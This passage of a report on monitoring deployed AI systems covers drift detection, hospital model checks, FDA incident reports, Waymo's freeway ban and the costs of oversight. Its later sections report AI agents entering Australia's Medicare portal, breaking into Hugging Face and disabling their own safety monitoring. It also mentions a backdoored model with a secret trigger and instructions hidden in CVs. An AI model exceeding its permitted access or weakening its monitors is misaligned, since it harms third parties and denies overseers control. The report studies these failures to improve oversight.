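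Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different triggers. A large shift in capability or in how often a model refuses requests would require a full re-evaluation. Drift in its answers to a large set of fixed prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the prompt, a filter or a tool would require a logged disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and they warn that a provider might keep a model's answers to the fixed prompts steady while its other answers drift. A log entry alone seems too little for a new tool or a prompt edit.

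### What current methods miss

Rare but serious errors are the hardest to track, as the five-year wait for 28,600 cases shows. A team can shorten the wait by collecting difficult cases on which the system already fails more often. If the hiring tool misjudges 20% of CVs with long career breaks, the team needs only about 110 such CVs to detect a rise to 30%. This works only for kinds of failure the team already knows about.

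A test with fixed prompts cannot rule out a change that appears only in particular circumstances. The bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning affected only resumed sessions, so a tester who sent single questions would have missed it. Betley's model with a secret trigger phrase would also have passed a test whose prompts didn't include the phrase. Some changes reach only certain users or regions, which may not include the tester's account.

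Outsiders also cannot reliably detect when a service uses a closely related model for a small share of its answers. With closed models, they have no trusted copy to compare against, so they can find out that a service has changed since last month, but not whether it was running the advertised model then. None of these methods would detect a recruiter who has stopped reading rejections, although the planted applications in Srivastava's scheduled challenges might.

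Researchers seldom know when a model really changed, which is the main obstacle to better detection methods. Chauvin and colleagues partly addressed this with TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered copies of open-weight models. It covers fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise, all in fairly small models, but not changes to prompts, filters or routing.

A provider could run a more realistic trial by making 120 changes to a test service on secret dates, 60 of them material, and having outside teams report what they noticed and when. The trial should measure the share of material changes each team caught, how many days it took, how many false alarms it raised and how much it spent. If a team caught all 60, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 5% on its true miss rate for changes of that kind. Providers could also confirm or deny past alarms, beginning with the 37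 that Chauvin and colleagues raised in 2025.

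## Whether monitoring leads to correction, and what it costs

An alarm about an AI system protects people only if someone receives it, understands it and acts in time. Any of these steps can fail even when the monitoring is accurate. For example, if the retailer's control chart shows a fall in the share of women shortlisted, applicants do not benefit until someone reads the alert and acts on it.

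### Which hospitals check their models

Researchers have studied monitoring more closely in hospitals than in most other places. A study in *Health Affairs* used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, most often to forecast how inpatients' health would change, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

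These figures refer to local evaluation, which Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* defines as a check using data from the hospital's own health system. Local checks matter because 79% of the hospitals with models got some of them from their electronic health records supplier, whose test results may come from very different patients. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check them. A hospital with less money that buys a model is therefore less likely to find out whether it works on its own patients.

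By 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of it after launch, but only 58% did so for most or all of their models. Another 18% didn't know whether they did. Only about half of US hospitals answered the survey, and a hospital that looked at one accuracy figure a year could answer yes, as could one that counted missing inputs every day. The answers also don't show what the checks found or whether anyone then changed a model.

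### Incident reports with the facts missing

When a medical device harms a patient or malfunctions dangerously, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, possibly because their makers report more diligently than others.

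Many of the AI reports lacked basic facts. None gave the location of the event, which was also missing from about 90% of reports on medical devices in general. The date was missing from 32% of the AI reports and 22% of reports overall, and the reporter's occupation from 30% and 13%. An AI device may work well in one hospital and badly in another, so the location is one of the most useful clues for an investigator. Manufacturers can't always fill these gaps later. The maker of a blood glucose monitor, for example, noted that one user had refused to help it troubleshoot.

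The form also classifies events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths, categories that fit a broken pump better than a model that has become less accurate for one group of patients. The sample contained two deaths, and according to the reports, the device was not at fault in either case.

Regulators elsewhere have similar trouble. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes searching several regulators' databases as "highly burdensome". The naming systems had no codes for AI, so the researchers had to identify the relevant devices partly by hand. A pattern spread over several countries could therefore easily go unnoticed.

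But some corrections start without an adverse-event report. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023 and found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. More devices had recalls than reports, so some recalls must have started another way, perhaps with the manufacturer's own tests. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI, perhaps because AI devices are safer or because their faults are harder to notice.

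### How California stopped Waymo's cars

In November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police hold back the vehicles behind them. Within days, on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

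The order applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Several things made a quick response possible. The cars made mistakes on public roads, where construction workers and police could see them, and a video of the car at the traffic break spread widely. The department could change Waymo's permit without first going to court or proving that anyone had been hurt. It could also restrict only freeway driving, which was less disruptive than banning the whole service.

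The repair has gone much less well. Waymo cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, which led to restrictions and corrective actions. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to deal with the problem. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that November's halt to freeway rides was Waymo's second of the year. Whatever evidence supported the cars' return to the freeways after May did not predict what would happen in November.

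The department will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. Reports from the road were enough to justify stopping the cars, but a fixed review is needed to test the repair before they go back. That review would need to cover many different construction sites, including layouts unlike the ones where Waymo's cars failed.

### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

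On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI research agent got into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data, and the government learned of this only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to date each step:

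| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 4 |

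The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff had begun work on a repair by 14 September, one working day after they saw the email.

Most of the delay was the time OpenAI took to detect the incident. A separate breach in July prompted it to review past behaviour, which is how it found the incident, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). A disclosure deadline like the EU's, 15 days from awareness, would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia by 27 August, saving only two of the 12 weeks.

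OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached records about individual patients. The company has since blocked live internet access in the affected research environments and expanded its monitoring.

Some security researchers doubt that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that needed no login. As of late September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders couldn't settle the question. The delay matters either way, because for at least four weeks OpenAI knew about a weakness in the portal that its owner didn't know about.

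The two cases differ too much to compare how good the monitoring was. Anyone nearby can see a car in a construction zone, while OpenAI had to find one agent's actions among billions of training and evaluation runs. Waymo also answers to an agency that issues its permit, while OpenAI needed no permit from Australia. But the dates do show that earlier detection would have saved the most time in Australia, and a better repair would have saved the most in California.

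### Alerts that didn't lead to action

Sometimes the right people receive an alert and decide to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents during a test of their cybersecurity skills. On-call staff investigated and judged that the test could continue. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

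The monitoring tool worked, and the staff apparently had the authority to stop the test. They underestimated the danger, as people often do when most alerts turn out to be harmless and stopping would delay colleagues' work.

A company can also detect a problem and not tell anyone outside. Nolan (2026) reported that unnamed OpenAI employees had known for weeks about a swarm of the company's agents targeting a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Monitors also need checking. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened some of its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

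### The cost of monitoring and the cost of reviews

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verifying a high-risk system's compliance would cost the supplier €3,000 to €7,500. It estimated that the time users spend on human oversight would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year. On those figures, a year of oversight costs about as much as one or two compliance checks. Both estimates predate today's language models, and the oversight estimate covers people supervising the system's decisions, not the statistical work of finding drift.

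The cost of repeated review is clearer for medical devices. In the 2025 financial year, the FDA charged $24,335 for its most common type of device application, or a quarter of that for a small business. It aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. A company that applied for four updates a year at the full rate would pay almost $100,000 in fees, on top of the cost of its own testing. This is one reason a company might want to get a list of changes approved in advance.

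Hours are easier to compare than prices. The retailer's monitoring of its hiring tool might look like this, beside a full review every quarter:

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Blind checks by recruiters | 50 applications a week, five minutes each | 217 |
| Reading the weekly figures | One hour a week | 52 |
| Investigating alarms | Seven a year, one working day each | 56 |
| **All monitoring** | | **325** |
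| **Quarterly full reviews** | Four a year, two working weeks each | **320** |

The totals are almost equal, but the two approaches differ in which faults they find and how quickly. If a fault begins at a random time and persists, the next quarterly review will start about six and a half weeks later on average. Monitoring would reveal a sudden collapse in women's shortlist rate within a week, but might need 11 weeks to detect a drop of two percentage points. It would also miss weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, such as a new way to hide instructions in a CV, whereas a reviewer could test for them.

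Most of the cost of monitoring a tool like this is paying people, and computing adds little. A second AI model that read 3,000 tokens for each of the 40,000 applications would process 120 million tokens a year, which would cost $240 at a price of $2 per million.

Too many alerts can waste the time of the people who receive them and make them less attentive. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug-safety warnings in medical software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Some of those overrides were justified, but a doctor who dismisses nine in ten warnings will eventually dismiss an important one.

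A monitor can raise far fewer alerts than that. OpenAI uses one to read the work of its internal coding agents, and over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team could investigate properly. The alert count doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed.

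Monitoring also carries a privacy risk, which is harder to measure in hours. OpenAI could find the Medicare incident in August only because it still had records from June of its own agents at work. Keeping customers' conversations for as long would make similar searches possible, but would also leave far more private material for someone to steal or misuse.

### What a delay costs

Full reviews have a cost that doesn't appear on any invoice, because they postpone repairs. Suppose an update would cut the hiring tool's error rate from 3% to 2%. The tool handles about 770 applications a week, so a two-week review before release would allow about 15 errors that the update could have prevented:

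770 × 0.01 × 2 ≈ 15

Releasing the update at once has its own risk. Suppose one update in ten makes the tool worse, raising the error rate by five percentage points, and the retailer needs three weeks to notice and reverse it. The average cost is about 12 errors per update:

0.1 × 770 × 0.05 × 3 ≈ 12

Immediate release does slightly better. But if the retailer needs six weeks to reverse a bad update, the average rises to 23 errors, and the retailer would do better to review first, provided that the review catches the bad updates. How much an organisation should review in advance therefore depends partly on how quickly it can correct a bad update. An organisation that can restore the old version within hours can release most updates after a short automated test, but it needs longer reviews if alerts have to wait for a monthly committee.

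This calculation counts all errors as equal and reversible. The ward alarm needs a review before release, even if releasing sooner gives better results on average, because its errors can lead to deaths, whereas a recruiter can reconsider a wrongly rejected applicant.

### Who pays and who can stop the system

In the Commission's estimates, the supplier pays to verify the system and the customer pays people to oversee it. The hospital surveys suggest that customers are often poorly placed to provide that oversight. Customers also duplicate one another's work. If 200 retailers each spent 80 hours running the same tests after the same update, they would spend 16,000 hours in total. The supplier could run the common tests once, publish the results and leave each retailer to check its own settings and applicants. Customers would then have to trust the supplier's tests or share the cost of an independent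 tester.

People harmed by a fault may have no say in how much companies spend on monitoring. An applicant who is wrongly rejected because monitoring missed a fault can't pay for better monitoring, and neither the vendor nor the retailer loses much from one such rejection. This is the main argument for making monitoring a legal duty instead of leaving it to each company's budget.

Who has the authority to stop a system is often less clear than who is responsible for checking it. In 2024, 74% of US hospitals with predictive AI reported that more than one body was accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. Several bodies may notice more problems than one would, but each may expect another to act.

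According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to define who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating the monitors from the owners keeps a product team from judging its own work, but it also means an alert must pass from one team to another before anything happens, so the monitors need some power of their own.

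One solution is to have an alert pause the activity automatically and require a named person to give written reasons for restarting it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff would then have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. They might still have continued it, but someone more senior could have read their reasons.

How much this rule disrupts legitimate work depends on how many alerts are false. If OpenAI's coding monitor covered 20 million sessions, pausing all 1,000 that it flagged would have interrupted one session in 20,000. But the monitor checks each session within 30 minutes after it ends, which is too late to prevent harm in that session. It would have to work faster to pause an agent before it acted.

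People are more willing to act when they can restrict a system without shutting it down. California could take Waymo off the freeways without taking it off every street, and the retailer could send all rejections to a recruiter without switching off its tool. If the only choices are to leave the system running or shut it down completely, whoever is on duty will tend to wait for more evidence. Regulators need similar options, but New York City's audit law doesn't provide them when a tool scores badly.

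### A comparison that could settle the matter

Companies could cheaply improve the evidence on correction by publishing five dates for every serious incident: when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when the company told those affected, when it limited the harm and when it finished the repair. With a few hundred such records, researchers could see which step usually takes longest.

A trial comparing different kinds of oversight would need about 900 systems in each group if it relied on natural failures. It would need far fewer if a harmless fault were planted in every system. For example, the vendor of a hiring tool could mix invented applicants with real ones and make the tool misjudge only the invented ones.

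The trial could assign systems at random to three groups with the same budget of staff hours. The first would have quarterly reviews. The second would have continuous monitoring by a team that could only recommend action, and the third would have the same monitoring by a team that could pause the system. The researchers would record how long each organisation took to notice the fault, report it and correct it.

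Correction times vary widely, so the researchers would compare their logarithms. If the standard deviation on that scale were 1, they could detect a halving of the typical time with 80% power and a 5% significance level using:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 33 systems in each group

The whole trial would need about 100 systems, which a few large vendors could supply. It would have to run for at least a year to give the quarterly reviews a fair test, and the faults would have to start on secret dates so that staff couldn't prepare.

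If the second group noticed faults sooner than the first but corrected them no faster, organisations would have little reason to buy more monitoring until they had changed who could act on it. If the third group corrected faults faster, that would suggest that the authority to pause a system helps more than extra measurements. The researchers would also need to count the third group's unnecessary pauses, because a team that stopped the tool every week would correct faults quickly but be too expensive to keep.
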